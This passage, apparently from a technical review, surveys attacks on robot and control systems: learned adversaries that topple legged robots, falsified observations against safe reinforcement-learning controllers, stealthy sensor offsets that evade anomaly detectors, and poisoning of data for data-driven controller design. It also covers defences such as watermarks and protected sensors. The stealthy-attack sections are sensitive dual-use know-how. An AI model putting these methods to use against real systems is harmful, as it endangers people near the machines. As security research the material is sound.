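On the real robot, Shi and colleagues attacked only the commands and the orientation estimate, because they could not reproduce the simulated forces. As in simulation, orientation errors of up to 3 degrees destabilised the robot, but errors of up to 2 degrees did not. They stopped the run before the robot hit the ground. The robot's real estimation errors reached almost 3 degrees during an ordinary indoor walk, so the size of the attack was realistic. The particular sequence of errors and commands would still be very unlikely to occur by chance.

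The adversary's success depended heavily on its reward. When Shi and colleagues gave it the negative of the controller's task reward, it failed to make the robot fall. A fall ended the run and left the controller with a reward of zero, while a robot that kept walking badly kept collecting penalties, so the adversary earned more by keeping the robot upright. They then penalised the adversary for every step before the robot fell and gave it extra reward for tilt, shaking and excessive motor torque, which worked. They also had to force the attacks to change smoothly, because otherwise the adversary jumped between extremes, unlike real sensor errors.

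### Later attacks on walking robots

The follow-up studies from 2025 extended this method rather than repeating the experiment. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) attacks a simulated ANYmal and returns to using the negative of the controller's reward as the attacker's reward, to avoid designing one by hand. By the reasoning above, this should produce falls only if the controller's reward scores a fall lower than bad walking. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a second quadruped, the Aliengo, also in simulation. It measures falls per control step rather than per run, so its rates are not directly comparable with the 100% from Zurich.

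Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, tested learned attacks on a controller for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. Their attacker receives a penalty for each step at which it interferes, so it has to learn when an attack is worthwhile. They trained the controller with domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics, noise and pushes at random during training. The controller completed 94.4% of runs under random perturbations, but none under the learned attacker, whose perturbations had the same size limits.

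The attacker did not interfere on flat ground, but did so briefly as the robot began to climb stairs. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, similarly argues that legged robots are most vulnerable at particular phases of a stride, when fewer feet support them. Tests that push at random moments will mostly miss these short periods.

### False readings and safe reinforcement learning

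Some controllers are trained with safe reinforcement learning, which maximises task reward while keeping the expected safety cost within a set limit. A controller that meets this limit under training conditions may exceed it when someone falsifies its sensor readings.

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of false readings: random noise, and readings chosen to change the controller's action as much as possible, to maximise the predicted safety cost, or to maximise the predicted reward. Maximising reward can also be unsafe because many tasks reward speed, and a robot that goes faster than it should may increase both its reward and its safety cost.

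*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that has 20 recordings of safe behaviour and a simulator of the task, but no access to the controller's internals. From these, the attacker learns a model of how the plant moves, a stand-in for the controller, and a score for how far a state departs from safe behaviour. At each step, it uses all three to choose small errors in the controller's observations that should push the plant towards unsafe states.

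In a simulated driving task, an attack raised the average safety cost per run from 0.01 to 11.93 but lowered the task reward only from 256.5 to 246.7, so an operator watching the reward would have noticed almost nothing. In a drone task, the cost rose from 0 to 256 out of a possible 300. The reward stayed below the 1,137 that the controller earned without an attack, but it rose from 829 to 964 as the attack got stronger, so a stronger attack can look like better performance than a weaker one.

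Fan and colleagues also tested a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. They altered the processed camera and motion data inside the robot's software. This attack assumes that the attacker has already compromised that software. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs under attack. It stayed on the track in all five runs with random errors within the same limit, and in all 20 runs without an attack.

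These costs are evidence of damage, but they cannot establish that any trajectory has unbounded cost. Each step adds at most 1, so a 300-step run costs at most 300, however far the state strays. An attack that ends runs early can also lower the total. In another drone task, as the attack grew stronger, the violation rate rose from 0.09 to 0.26 per step, but the share of runs that ended early rose from 4% to 94%.

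A finite run can show that the state will grow without limit only if the state reaches a region where the plant's equations imply such growth. In the running example, that region is where the error exceeds 5. For a robot in a simulator, a tester can usually establish only a fall or a collision, which is serious enough for most purposes.

### Training against an adversary

Engineers can use an adversary to train a better controller. In adversarial training, the two take turns learning, each staying fixed while the other learns. The adversary concentrates on conditions that the controller currently handles badly, whereas domain randomisation covers a broad range of conditions. Engineers can also use the failures the adversary finds as training data for a controller with a proof of stability.

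The method is hard to stabilise if the adversary's reward is the controller's cost, because the adversary then learns to push ever harder. In the running example, a push of 2 is far more than the motor can counter, so the system diverges under every rule the learner tries, and the huge costs of those runs obscure the differences between a good rule and a bad one.

*Taming the Adversary* deals with this by making the adversary maximise a ratio:

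(discounted sum of running costs) / (discounted sum of squared disturbances).

The adversary now gains from a larger disturbance only if the cost grows proportionally faster than the squared disturbance. While the running example's motor is unsaturated, doubling the push doubles the error and quadruples both the summed cost and the summed squared disturbance, so their ratio stays the same. Without discounting, the ratio is about 3.6 over 16 steps for any steady push up to 0.71. A steady push of 0.8 saturates the motor, and the ratio rises to 12.7. Maximizing the ratio therefore favors disturbances that make the controller break down over ones that are merely large.

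A hard limit is still needed, because the ratio keeps rising for still larger pushes on this unstable plant and levels off only around 1,440. The paper's experiments also cap the adversary's force.

The new method's measured gains depend on the task. In simulations of a double pendulum under a constant sideways force of 4, the pendulum fell in 8% of runs with the new method, compared with 54% to 100% with the five main alternatives. At a force of 6, beyond the range used in training, it fell in 78% of runs with the new method, only slightly better than the rest. On a single pendulum, the method performed worse than ordinary training even without any disturbance, and under strong force a learned adversary that used the same force limits but not the ratio did at least as well.

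Adversarial training also needs enough time. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025), Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues trained controllers for a simulated drone while either an adversary or random noise altered the aircraft's aerodynamics. After 500 rounds, the adversarially trained controllers strayed 4.2 metres from the path on average, compared with 4.9 metres for those trained with random noise. After 100 rounds, the adversarially trained controllers were worse, at 5.8 metres compared with 4.8, probably because they had to deal with the adversary before they had learned to fly well.

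Constant attack can also make a controller overcautious, so Zhang and colleagues made their attacker selective. Their adversarially trained humanoid climbed real stairs in 85% of 20 attempts, compared with 45% for the controller trained with domain randomisation, and its success rate on slopes rose from 55% to 90%. These tests included no attacks, so they measure only how well the robot copes with difficult terrain.

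### What a fresh adversary still finds

A controller that withstands the adversary it trained with may have learned to counter only that adversary's attacks. A stricter test is to freeze the controller and train a new adversary against it. Neither *Taming the Adversary* nor Marquis and colleagues did this. The pendulum tests used constant forces or changed masses, and the drone comparison used an adversary trained against a different controller. Their results show better performance under new conditions, but not how the controllers would perform against a new adversary trained to defeat them.

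The table shows what happened when researchers tested retrained controllers against learned attacks.

| Retrained controller | Attack in the final test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple quadruped controller, Shi and colleagues | New adversary, free to push from a side that retraining had left out | Robot falls |
| Competition quadruped controller, Shi and colleagues | New adversary, orientation errors up to 5 degrees | No fall found |
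| Humanoid controller, Zhang and colleagues | Learned attacker | 95.7% of runs succeed |
| Circling car, Fan and colleagues | Attack fitted to each controller | Safety cost 65 to 72, against 97 without retraining |
| Drone, Fan and colleagues | Attack fitted to each controller | Safety cost 108 to 259, against 66 without retraining |

Retraining a controller on known attacks can leave it vulnerable to others. The clearest example is a simple quadruped controller tested by Shi and colleagues. They first let an adversary push the robot to one side only and retrained the controller on the resulting attacks. They then trained a new adversary that could push to either side, and it mainly pushed in the direction the retraining had not covered.

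The result for the competition controller is much more encouraging. During retraining, the learned adversary replaced random disturbances only 5% of the time. Afterwards, new adversaries did not make the robot fall, either in simulation or on the real robot, even with errors of up to 5 degrees and extra pushes from an operator. The controller tracked its commands about as accurately as before. But these tests used the same search method on one robot, so another method, or an adversary with access to another channel, might still make it fall.

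The figure for the humanoid is harder to interpret because Zhang and colleagues do not describe training a new attacker against the finished controller. The result could partly reflect the controller's earlier training against the old attacker.

Fan and colleagues found that a controller's protection against noise is a poor guide to its protection against an attack. For the circling car, the three retrained controllers had safety costs of 0.1 to 15 under random errors, compared with 48 for the original, but most of that advantage disappeared under the learned attack. For the drone, retraining made the results worse. A defence that worked better penalises the controller during training if small changes in its readings cause large changes in its actions. One version cut the circling car's cost under attack from 97 to 0.8, although the cost rose to 7.5 when the attacker had access to the controller's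 internals. Controllers trained this way can also become much less useful, and one drone controller received less than half the original's reward without an attack.

Many defences also treat each false reading in isolation. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *TCRL* that an attacker can build up errors over time, and that a controller trained against one fixed attacker may be weak against another. Their method trains the controller on an estimate of the worst future safety cost instead of on a particular attacker's behaviour. Under attacks that build up over time, it reduced the safety cost by a factor of up to 190 compared with other methods, the best result from four tasks. The estimate covers only perturbations within limits the designer chose, so it doesn't account for an attacker who can exceed them.

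## False sensor readings that raise no alarm

The attacks on readings described so far stayed within a limit the tester chose, such as an orientation error of 3 degrees, but an attacker who controls a sensor can report any value. An alarm usually constrains such an attacker, because many control systems compare their readings with the plant's expected behaviour and start a recovery procedure when the two disagree. A stealthy attack does not trigger the alarm, because it leaves the measurements statistically almost the same as they would be without it. If the plant is unstable without feedback, a stealthy attack can move the state as far as the attacker likes.

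### What an anomaly detector compares

An anomaly detector uses a model of the plant to predict the next reading, then subtracts the prediction from the reading that arrives. The difference is the residual. For the running example with reading y, it is

r(t+1) = y(t+1) − 1.2y(t) − u(t).

If the sensor is exact and nobody has tampered with its readings, the residual equals the disturbance w(t). Suppose the disturbance is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the alarm sounds whenever the residual exceeds 0.31 in either direction, it will give a false alarm about once in 500 steps.

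This is the one-sensor version of the chi-squared detector, which *Learning-Based Vulnerability Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khazraei, Hallyburton and colleagues, 2022) describes for plants with many sensors. The detector squares the residual, weights it by its normal variance and compares the result with a threshold. Other detectors add up residuals over time, so they also catch small, persistent shifts. The threshold's reliability depends on how well the assumed noise matches the real noise. *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) notes that real sensor data often contain more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, and sets the threshold from attack-free recordings instead.

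Such a detector catches a crude attack. If an attacker suddenly makes every reading 1 too low, the first false reading produces a residual of about −1, ten standard deviations from normal. After that, the residual is w + 0.2 at every step, because the offset stays at 1, whereas the plant would have increased a real difference of 1 to 1.2 by the next step. The extra 0.2 sets off the alarm about one step in seven.

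### An offset that follows the plant

Now let the offset s grow exactly as the plant's own error would without control, so that s(t+1) = 1.2s(t), and let the sensor report y = x − s. Then

y(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t) − 1.2s(t) = 1.2y(t) + u(t) + w(t).

The false readings obey the plant's equation exactly. The controller computes u from y, so the readings match those of a healthy closed loop that started slightly lower. The residual is −s(0) + w at the first false reading and w at every later one. The motor's limit doesn't change this, because the clipped command also depends only on y.

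The table starts from rest with an offset of 0.01 and no disturbance.

| Step | Reading | True error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| 30 | 0.00 | 2.37 |
| 35 | 0.00 | 5.91 |
| 40 | 0.00 | 14.70 |

In this example, the controller receives false readings near zero and commands almost nothing, so the plant is effectively in open loop and its error grows without any outside push. If the plant breaks at an error of 3, it breaks at step 32. From step 35, the motor is too weak to bring the plant back, even if the true readings return.

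### Stealth against every detector

Evading one particular alarm is a weak standard for stealth, since the operator could install a better one. *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (Khazraei and Pajic, 2023) therefore defines stealth against all detectors. An attack is ε-stealthy if no detector's probability of detecting it at any time exceeds that detector's false-alarm probability by more than ε, even if the detector uses every reading since the plant was switched on.

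A sufficient condition for the attack to be ε-stealthy is that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the readings with and without the attack never exceeds log(1/(1 − ε²)). This divergence is a standard measure of how much evidence data provide for one distribution over another. Some earlier definitions of stealthiness let it grow steadily over time, so a detector that ran long enough would eventually succeed, but under this definition running longer does not help.

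In the running example, all the evidence of the attack is in the first false reading, which is off by 0.01 against noise of 0.1. Even a detector that knows exactly when the attack would begin can therefore achieve a detection rate at most 4 percentage points above its false-alarm rate. If the attacker starts with 0.001 instead, that margin falls to 0.4 points and the drift takes 13 steps longer. Reducing the noise helps the operator very little, because an attacker who faces half the noise can halve the initial offset, which makes the drift only about four steps longer. The attack does need some noise, though. Khazraei and Pajic note that in a plant with no noise, any change to the readings is detectable in principle.

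### The theorem for nonlinear plants

Khazraei and Pajic extend this to a plant x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) + w(t) whose sensors report h(x(t)) plus noise. Their theorem has two main conditions.

1. The closed loop forgets its starting point. Take two copies of the plant with its controller, give both the same disturbances and start them a distance d apart. After t steps they are at most κdλᵗ apart, where κ is a constant and λ is below 1.
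2. The open-loop plant does the opposite. Near any starting state there is another, as close as one likes, from which the same inputs lead to a trajectory that ends up further away than any given distance.

If both conditions hold, then for every ε above zero and every distance α, however large, there are false readings that stay ε-stealthy forever and at some point move the state at least α from where it would have been without the attack. The theorem assumes normally distributed noise and an attacker who controls all the sensors and knows f, h, the state and the commands.

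The proof follows the linear case. The false readings describe a fictitious plant that starts a small distance s(0) from the real one and receives the same commands and disturbances. Together with the controller it forms an ordinary closed loop, so by the first condition its readings converge to those of the plant without an attack. The evidence available at each step is at most proportional to the squared difference between the two, which shrinks like λ²ᵗ. Over all time it adds up to at most

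C s(0)² / (1 − λ²),

where C depends on the noise, the sensors and the controller. The attacker chooses s(0) and can make this as small as necessary. Meanwhile the real and the fictitious plant are two copies of the open-loop plant with identical inputs, and the second condition drives them apart. Many controllers work from an estimate of the state rather than from raw readings. Khazraei and Pajic prove that this estimate also converges to what it would have been, so monitoring the estimate adds nothing.

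In a simulation of a quadrotor hovering at a height of 10 metres, the attack started with an offset of size 0.00001 and moved the quadrotor 20 metres sideways in 50 seconds. The attacker could set the direction by choosing which component of the initial offset was nonzero.

### Why good stabilisation helps the attacker

Control designers want the first condition to hold, because a loop in which the effect of the starting point fades quickly also recovers quickly from shocks. In such a loop, the small jump at the start of the attack fades quickly too. Under the rule −0.7x, the difference between the false readings and normal ones halves at every step. Under −1.2x it is gone after one step, while under the weaker −0.25x it takes 14 steps to halve. Throughout the attack, the controller keeps the fictitious plant at its target, and the readings look normal.

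A weaker rule would not have exposed the attack in the running example, because the detector there knows the plant exactly and its evidence comes entirely from the first false reading, which is the same under every rule. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022) draws this distinction more generally. The attacker can ignore the control design when the plant and controller are both linear, but when the plant is nonlinear, faster convergence of the closed loop strengthens the attack's guarantee of stealth.

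Weakening the controller is no defence in either case, because the plant would then perform poorly even without an attack. Designers may have more influence over how unstable the plant is. If the error grew by 2% per step instead of 20%, an offset of 0.01 would take 289 steps rather than 32 to reach 3, giving an operator more time to notice the drift by other means.

### Controllers that act on camera images

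For camera images, where subtracting an offset makes no sense, Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic consider an attacker who replaces each image with the one the camera would have taken in the fictitious state. The controller may be a neural network that turns images directly into commands. They assume that the resulting closed loop is stable and that the network responds smoothly, but the attacker doesn't need to know how the network works.

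One test used a simulated car travelling at 25 metres per second, with a lane-keeping controller trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker shifted each image sideways and altered the measured heading to match. The car drifted to the left or the right of the road, depending on the sign of the initial offset. Across 1,000 runs, two standard detectors raised alarms no more often during the attack than before it.

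The model behind that attack contains no exponential growth. A heading error of 0.001 radians moves a car at this speed 2.5 centimetres sideways every second, or 75 centimetres in half a minute, and the attack hides this steady drift. Many vehicles drift in the same way without being considered unstable. *On the Stealth of Unbounded Attacks Under Non-Negative-Kernel Feedback* (2025) studies the related question of when false readings that grow as a power of time can stay hidden.

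The attack also drove the rod into the unsafe region in a second simulation, of a pendulum watched by a camera. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic state that this pendulum satisfies the conditions of their main theorem if the attacker's estimate of its state is accurate enough. But with the constants they report, one term alone is at least 0.33 × 0.2 = 0.066, which exceeds the limit of 0.057. The simulation is still evidence that such attacks work, but it doesn't illustrate the theorem.

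This attack requires more access than putting a sticker on a road sign, because the false images must agree with one another and with the other sensors over hundreds of frames. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic therefore assume that the attacker alters the images in software, for example by modifying the camera's firmware or intercepting its link to the controller. Their guarantee of stealth is weaker if the perception network is inaccurate, and it weakens further the longer the attack lasts, but an inaccurate network also makes the car drive worse when it is not under attack. Tests that add small perturbations to images do not cover this attack, because each false image can be an ordinary picture of the wrong situation.

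### What the attacker has to know

For a linear plant, the attacker needs little information. The offset follows s(t+1) = As(t) and the readings are off by Cs(t), where the matrix A describes how the plant evolves without control and C describes what the sensors measure. Khazraei and Pajic point out that the attacker does not need to know the controller, the commands or the current state, whereas earlier work assumed that the attacker knew the full model and the controller.

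An error in the attacker's model shifts the residual. If the attacker in the running example believes that the growth factor is 1.21, the residual shifts at every step by a hundredth of the current offset. When the offset reaches 3, the shift is 0.03, which is less than a third of the noise, and the plant has already broken. At an offset of 14.7, the shift would be about 0.15, and a detector that adds up residuals would soon catch it. An attacker needs an exact model to stay hidden permanently, but a good approximation is enough to break this plant because the attack only has to go undetected for about 30 steps.

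Nonlinear plants are harder to attack without raising an alarm. Khazraei and Pajic used a linear approximation of the plant's motion to attack a simulated pole balanced on a cart. By the time the pole had tilted 23 degrees, the alarm rate had risen almost tenfold, but only from its normal 0.2% of steps to about 2%.

An attack based on the full nonlinear model avoids this problem, but it generally requires the attacker to track the plant's state during the attack. If the attacker can only estimate the state, the estimation error adds to the evidence of the attack at every step, and the theorem no longer guarantees that detectability can be made arbitrarily small. In the cart simulation, the detectors could catch an attacker whose estimates were off by up to 0.5, but an attack with errors of at most 0.05 was much harder to detect. The pole's tilt kept growing in both cases. Sensor noise hides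 the attack but also makes the attacker's estimate less accurate, unless the attacker has separate sensors.

### Plants that are stable without feedback

If the growth factor were 0.8 instead of 1.2, the hidden offset would shrink by a fifth at every step. To keep it constant, the attacker would have to add to it at every step, and each addition would show in the residual. A residual shift of 0.05, half the noise, would sustain an offset of at most 0.25, and evidence of the attack would keep accumulating.

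In a linear plant with a Kalman filter, the usual method of estimating the state from noisy readings, false sensor readings can cause unlimited error without triggering the standard detector only if the plant is unstable. Khazraei, Hallyburton and colleagues give this as an established result. For nonlinear plants with camera-based control, Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic say that open-loop stability can provide security, but they do not prove it. They stress that their conditions for vulnerability are only sufficient, so a plant that fails to meet them may still be vulnerable.

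A plant that is stable without feedback can still be damaged. An offset of 0.25 is enough to destroy a plant whose margin is smaller than that. An attacker who can change commands as well as readings doesn't need the plant to be unstable, because they can drive it directly and subtract the effect from the sensor readings.

### Protected sensors and authenticated readings

Suppose the running example had a second sensor that the attacker could not touch. The compromised sensor would report an error near zero while the second reported the drift, and the attack would fail. With several state variables, the attacker's success depends on which sensors respond to the unstable motion. Let v be an unstable direction, meaning a combination of state variables that grows by a fixed factor at each step without control. The entries of Cv show how strongly each sensor responds to v. According to a result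 by Khazraei, Hallyburton and colleagues, an attacker can cause unlimited stealthy error if and only if, for some unstable direction v, every sensor with a nonzero entry in Cv is compromised.

A designer can use this to decide which sensors to protect. One trusted sensor that responds to every unstable direction is enough to rule out unlimited error if the detector uses it. This guarantee holds only for linear plants, and an attacker can still hide an offset within that sensor's noise. The trusted sensor should also be a different type from the others, because a tone that makes one gyroscope resonate may also affect an identical spare.

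Cryptographic authentication protects the link between sensor and controller. With it, the controller can confirm that a reading arrived unaltered and, if the reading carries a counter or time stamp, that it is not an old one. Authentication cannot show that the sensor measured correctly, so it does not stop false readings from a resonating gyroscope or from tampered firmware that signs false values.

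Authenticating only some of the readings helps a great deal. If every tenth reading in the running example is authentic, an offset can grow by a factor of only about 5 before a true reading arrives. The offset then appears as a jump in the residual, and the controller starts to correct the error. To stay below the alarm threshold of 0.31, the attacker has to keep the offset to roughly 0.31. Without authenticated readings, a safety filter that allows for errors up to a fixed size gives no protection once the offset exceeds that size.

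### Added test signals

In a replay attack, the attacker records readings during normal operation and later plays them back while the plant does something else. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (Chen, Cecilia and colleagues, 2026) shows that a residual detector alone may miss such an attack on nonlinear plants. In the running example, the controller computes the same commands from the old readings as it did the first time, so the readings still fit the plant's equation and the residual is the old disturbance. Meanwhile, the real plant drifts away because the commands it receives are unrelated to its state.

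A watermark is a small secret random signal that the operator adds to the commands. Replayed readings contain the plant's response to an old watermark, so they don't match the detector's prediction, which is based on the current one. In the running example, a watermark as strong as the disturbance triples the variance of the residual during a replay, but it also disturbs the plant, doubling the average squared error in normal operation. Chen and colleagues design the watermark, controller and state estimator together to improve this trade-off. As an alternative, they discuss encoding the measurements with random numbers known to both sensor and controller, which requires the two to share information in advance or have an extra channel.

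*Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) gives a much broader guarantee. Under appropriate conditions, false sensors that escape detection can add only distortion with zero average power, regardless of the attack strategy. *Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems* (2017) extends this property to general linear plants, but only for specific attack models. *A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025) explains the method using a plant with one state variable, which has the same form as the running example.

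The growing offset in the running example passes this test. The distortion is what the false readings add to the residual, and the offset adds 0.01 once and nothing afterwards, so the distortion's average power goes to zero while the state diverges. Keeping the watermark secret doesn't help, because the attacker subtracts the offset from a live reading that already contains the correct response to the watermark. *A Survey of Cybersecurity of Digital Manufacturing* (2020) states that malicious sensors cannot worsen measures such as quadratic cost without detection. That can hold for a plant that is stable without feedback, but the running example is a counterexample for unstable plants. A secret watermark might help on a nonlinear plant where the effect of a command depends on the state, since the attacker then needs the actual commands to compute the offset.

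Recent work adapts watermarks to more complicated plants. *DynaMark* (2025) criticises existing designs for assuming linear plants, normally distributed noise and a fixed watermark strength, and uses reinforcement learning to vary the strength during operation. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) applies watermarking to a simulated camera-guided robot arm that works near a moving human arm. A neural network predicts a compressed version of the next images from the watermarked commands, and a detector adds up the mismatches. If evidence of a replay persists, a simple backup controller brings the arm to a smooth stop.

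Parameshwaran and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot falsify the joint and velocity sensors the backup relies on or measure the watermark. Their analysis covers replayed images but not live images shifted by a growing offset, which would contain the current watermark's effect. Stopping is a reasonable response for an arm that can stand still, but a drone or a balancing robot needs working feedback to stay upright, so it still needs at least one trustworthy reading after an alarm.

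## Corrupted training data and cost signals

Falsifying live readings requires an attacker to be active while the plant runs. An attacker who alters the controller's training data can instead act once, before the controller exists, and cause damage through the finished controller without tampering with any sensor or motor.

### From recorded data to a controller

A controller designed from recorded data depends entirely on that data, whether the designer first fits a model or computes the controller directly. In the running example, suppose the data contain two undisturbed steps from a state of 1. The next state is 1.2 with no action and 2.2 with an action of 1, which implies a pole of 1.2 and an input coefficient of 1. If someone changes the two results to 3.2 and 4.2, the data imply a pole of 3.2 instead.

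*Adversarial Destabilization Attacks to Direct Data-Driven Control* (Sasahara, 2025) mentions that an attacker could corrupt training data by intercepting it on a network or infecting the device that logs it. Manufacturers that pool data from vehicle fleets or buy it from suppliers have more points where an attacker could tamper with it. In reinforcement learning, the attacker can also falsify the cost signal or alter the trained neural network.

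### A shift that defeats every stabilising linear design

*Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, by Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, proves in three steps that one simple alteration to the data works against any designer who chooses a stabilising linear rule u = Kx. The true plant is x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), where A and B are matrices. With several state variables, the eigenvalues of the closed-loop matrix A + BK take the place of the pole, and the loop is stable if they all have magnitude below 1.

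1. The attacker adds d times the current state to every recorded next state and leaves the inputs alone. The file now describes a plant with matrix A + dI, where I is the identity matrix.
2. The designer chooses a K that stabilises this apparent plant. Every eigenvalue μ of A + dI + BK therefore has size below 1.
3. The real closed loop is A + BK, the same matrix minus dI. Its eigenvalues are μ − d, and their size is at least |d| − |μ|. If |d| is 2 or more, this exceeds 1 for every eigenvalue.

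The attacker does not need to know A, B or the design method. In the running example, d = 2 gives an apparent pole of 3.2. A designer who wants to remove the error in one step picks u = −3.2x. The real plant then follows x(t+1) = −2x(t), so the error doubles in size and changes sign at every step.

That calculation ignores the clip, which limits the motor to 1. With the clip, the error fluctuates within 0.625 instead of growing, because the overcorrection can't exceed the motor's limit. A shift of −2 is worse for this plant. The apparent pole is then −0.8, and every gain that stabilises the apparent plant lies between −0.2 and 1.8. With these gains, the motor either pushes the wrong way or resists too weakly, so any nonzero error grows without limit, with or without the clip.

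### How visible the shift is

A shift of 2 is very large for most plants. If the designer stores separate one-step experiments, the attacker can alter each result on its own. In a continuous record, each result is also the starting point of the next step, so an altered result would no longer match the start of the step that follows. Digge and colleagues therefore give a second construction that computes a complete false trajectory from the recorded data, again without knowing A or B.

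The false trajectory is consistent but may look implausible. In the running example, an initial error of 1 grows to about 15 after 15 steps with no action. With an apparent pole of 3.2, the recorded error would reach 38 million in the same number of steps.

With a shift of −2, the false record stays small in this example, but it implies that an undisturbed error would change sign at every step with no controller attached. A simple first-order physical process never does this when sampled at regular intervals. For most other plants, even this shift produces explosive records. By the same arithmetic as in the proof, the shift moves any eigenvalue of size below 1 to a size above 1, so every motion that really dies out appears to grow. In the simulated chemical reactor that Digge and colleagues use, some motions in the false record grow by a factor of about 1.6 per step.

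An engineer with even rough knowledge of the plant should notice this, or at least question data in which a balancing robot seems to triple its tilt between samples, but an automated design program may not. In the reactor simulation, the program accepted the false data and returned a gain that stabilised the apparent plant. The attack also worked with measurement noise of up to 0.05, although stronger noise required a larger shift.

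### Smaller changes by a better-informed attacker

The factor of 2 is needed to ensure that no gain stabilises both the apparent and the real plant. Digge and colleagues prove that for any smaller uniform shift, some gain stabilises both, but the designer may not choose it. The figures in the table apply to a designer who minimises the same undiscounted cost that made −0.7x optimal.

| Shift d | Apparent pole | Designer's rule | Real closed-loop factor, motor unsaturated |
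|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | −0.70x | 0.50 |
| +1 | 2.2 | −1.80x | −0.60 |
| +2 | 3.2 | −2.91x | −1.71 |
| −0.8 | 0.4 | −0.15x | 1.05 |
| −2 | −0.8 | +0.37x | 1.57 |

An attacker who knows this design method needs a shift of only about −0.7. The plant then appears to settle on its own, so the designer saves control effort by choosing a gain that is too weak for the real plant. An apparent pole of 0.5 looks strange only to a designer who knows that the plant falls over without control.

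An attacker with complete knowledge can succeed with far smaller changes. Sasahara considers one who knows the plant, the clean data and the design algorithm, and who changes each number in the data in the direction that most increases the largest closed-loop eigenvalue. For a simulated system of three connected tanks, changes of 0.1% to 0.5% of the data's amplitude could make the loop unstable, and the altered data looked the same as the original when plotted. Across the benchmark systems, the changes needed to destabilise the loop were at most about a tenth the size of the random noise needed to do the same.

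The design method contributes to this sensitivity. It represents the controller as a weighted combination of recorded samples, and many combinations can fit a long record, including any false detail in it, equally well. One defence is regularisation, a penalty that draws the solution towards the controller that an ordinary least-squares model of the plant would give. In several benchmarks, it cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 5% or less, with little loss of performance. A second defence guarantees stability for every change up to a chosen size, but the controller performs worse as that size increases.

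Keeping the data secret also helps. Sasahara found that an attack designed on one record of the plant transferred only moderately well to another. So an attacker who can alter the file but can't read it first is much less dangerous than these percentages suggest.

### False readings during data collection

The attacker can also falsify sensor readings while the operator collects training data. *Stealthy Sensor Attacks Against Direct Data-Driven Controllers* (Anand, 2025) studies this attack when the operator doesn't know the plant's dynamics, so the alarm can't compare readings with predictions. It only checks whether the readings are too large relative to the inputs.

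The attacker first chooses a gain that would destabilise the real plant, then invents a plant that this gain stabilises and sends the invented plant's readings. In the running example, the real error grows by 10% per step under the rule −0.1x. The attacker could invent the plant x(t+1) = 0.1x(t) + u(t), because the same rule removes its error in one step. The attacker can scale down the whole invented response to stay below any alarm threshold.

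This guarantee is weaker than the one for a shift of 2. Anand proves only that the operator could arrive at the destabilising gain. Here, the operator could instead choose −0.7x, which would also stabilise the invented plant and would keep the real one safe.

A second attack tries to raise the control cost rather than destabilize the plant. In a simulated plant with three state variables, it raised the cost from about 62 to 244 while the readings stayed below the alarm threshold. The operator can also check whether the recorded inputs and states are linearly independent. They must be if the plant is linear and the inputs were varied enough, so a file that fails this test is suspect.

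Anand suggests choosing inputs so that a constant bias in the readings fails the test. This offers little protection, because even then only one size of bias destroys the independence, and an attacker can choose a slightly different one.

### What the dataset alone cannot show

Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026), in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, ask what a designer can conclude when some stored measurements are protected and others may have been altered in any way. They assume that the inputs are also protected and that the designer knows which measurements are protected.

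Suppose the running example has a second sensor that measures the load on a joint, and the load is always 2x. An attacker subtracts x from every stored load reading, so the file shows a load equal to x. A clean file from a different plant, one whose load really is x, would contain the same numbers, so a detector that accepts the clean file must also accept the poisoned one.

Redundant sensors can expose a false reading when the designer knows how the sensors relate to the state. Here the designer has to learn that relation from the same dataset, so extra sensors don't remove this problem, even if the designer knows that the attacker altered only one channel. An engineer can still notice a large shift by recognising an absurd growth rate, because that judgement uses knowledge from outside the dataset.

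Two further limits follow.

- Unprotected data cannot improve a worst-case guarantee. Any plant that fits the protected data also fits the whole file, since an attack could explain every remaining mismatch.
- No design based on the file alone can guarantee a hard limit on an unprotected output. If the load must stay below 1.5, a controller that keeps x within 1.2 appears safe according to the file, but the real load can reach 2.4.

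The second limit means that the file isn't enough to rule out the real plant exceeding its bound, not that the plant will exceed it. Shinohara and colleagues conclude that every measurement involved in a hard safety limit should be kept in protected storage. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026) studies the related problem of poisoned data that keep their anomaly scores, both for designers who fit a model first and for those who do not.

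### Starting from protected data

Shinohara and colleagues propose starting with the protected data and using live readings to repair the rest. Their controller plans a few steps ahead using recorded trajectories instead of a model.

1. At first it uses only the protected data and adds a small random signal to its actions, so that the live data become varied enough to learn from.
2. It then uses the live readings to learn how the unprotected outputs depend on recent actions and protected outputs. In the example above, it would learn that the load is 2x.
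3. It applies this relation to the old file, reconstructs the true values and replaces the false ones. The difference reveals the attack.
4. From then on it plans with the repaired data and enforces all the limits.

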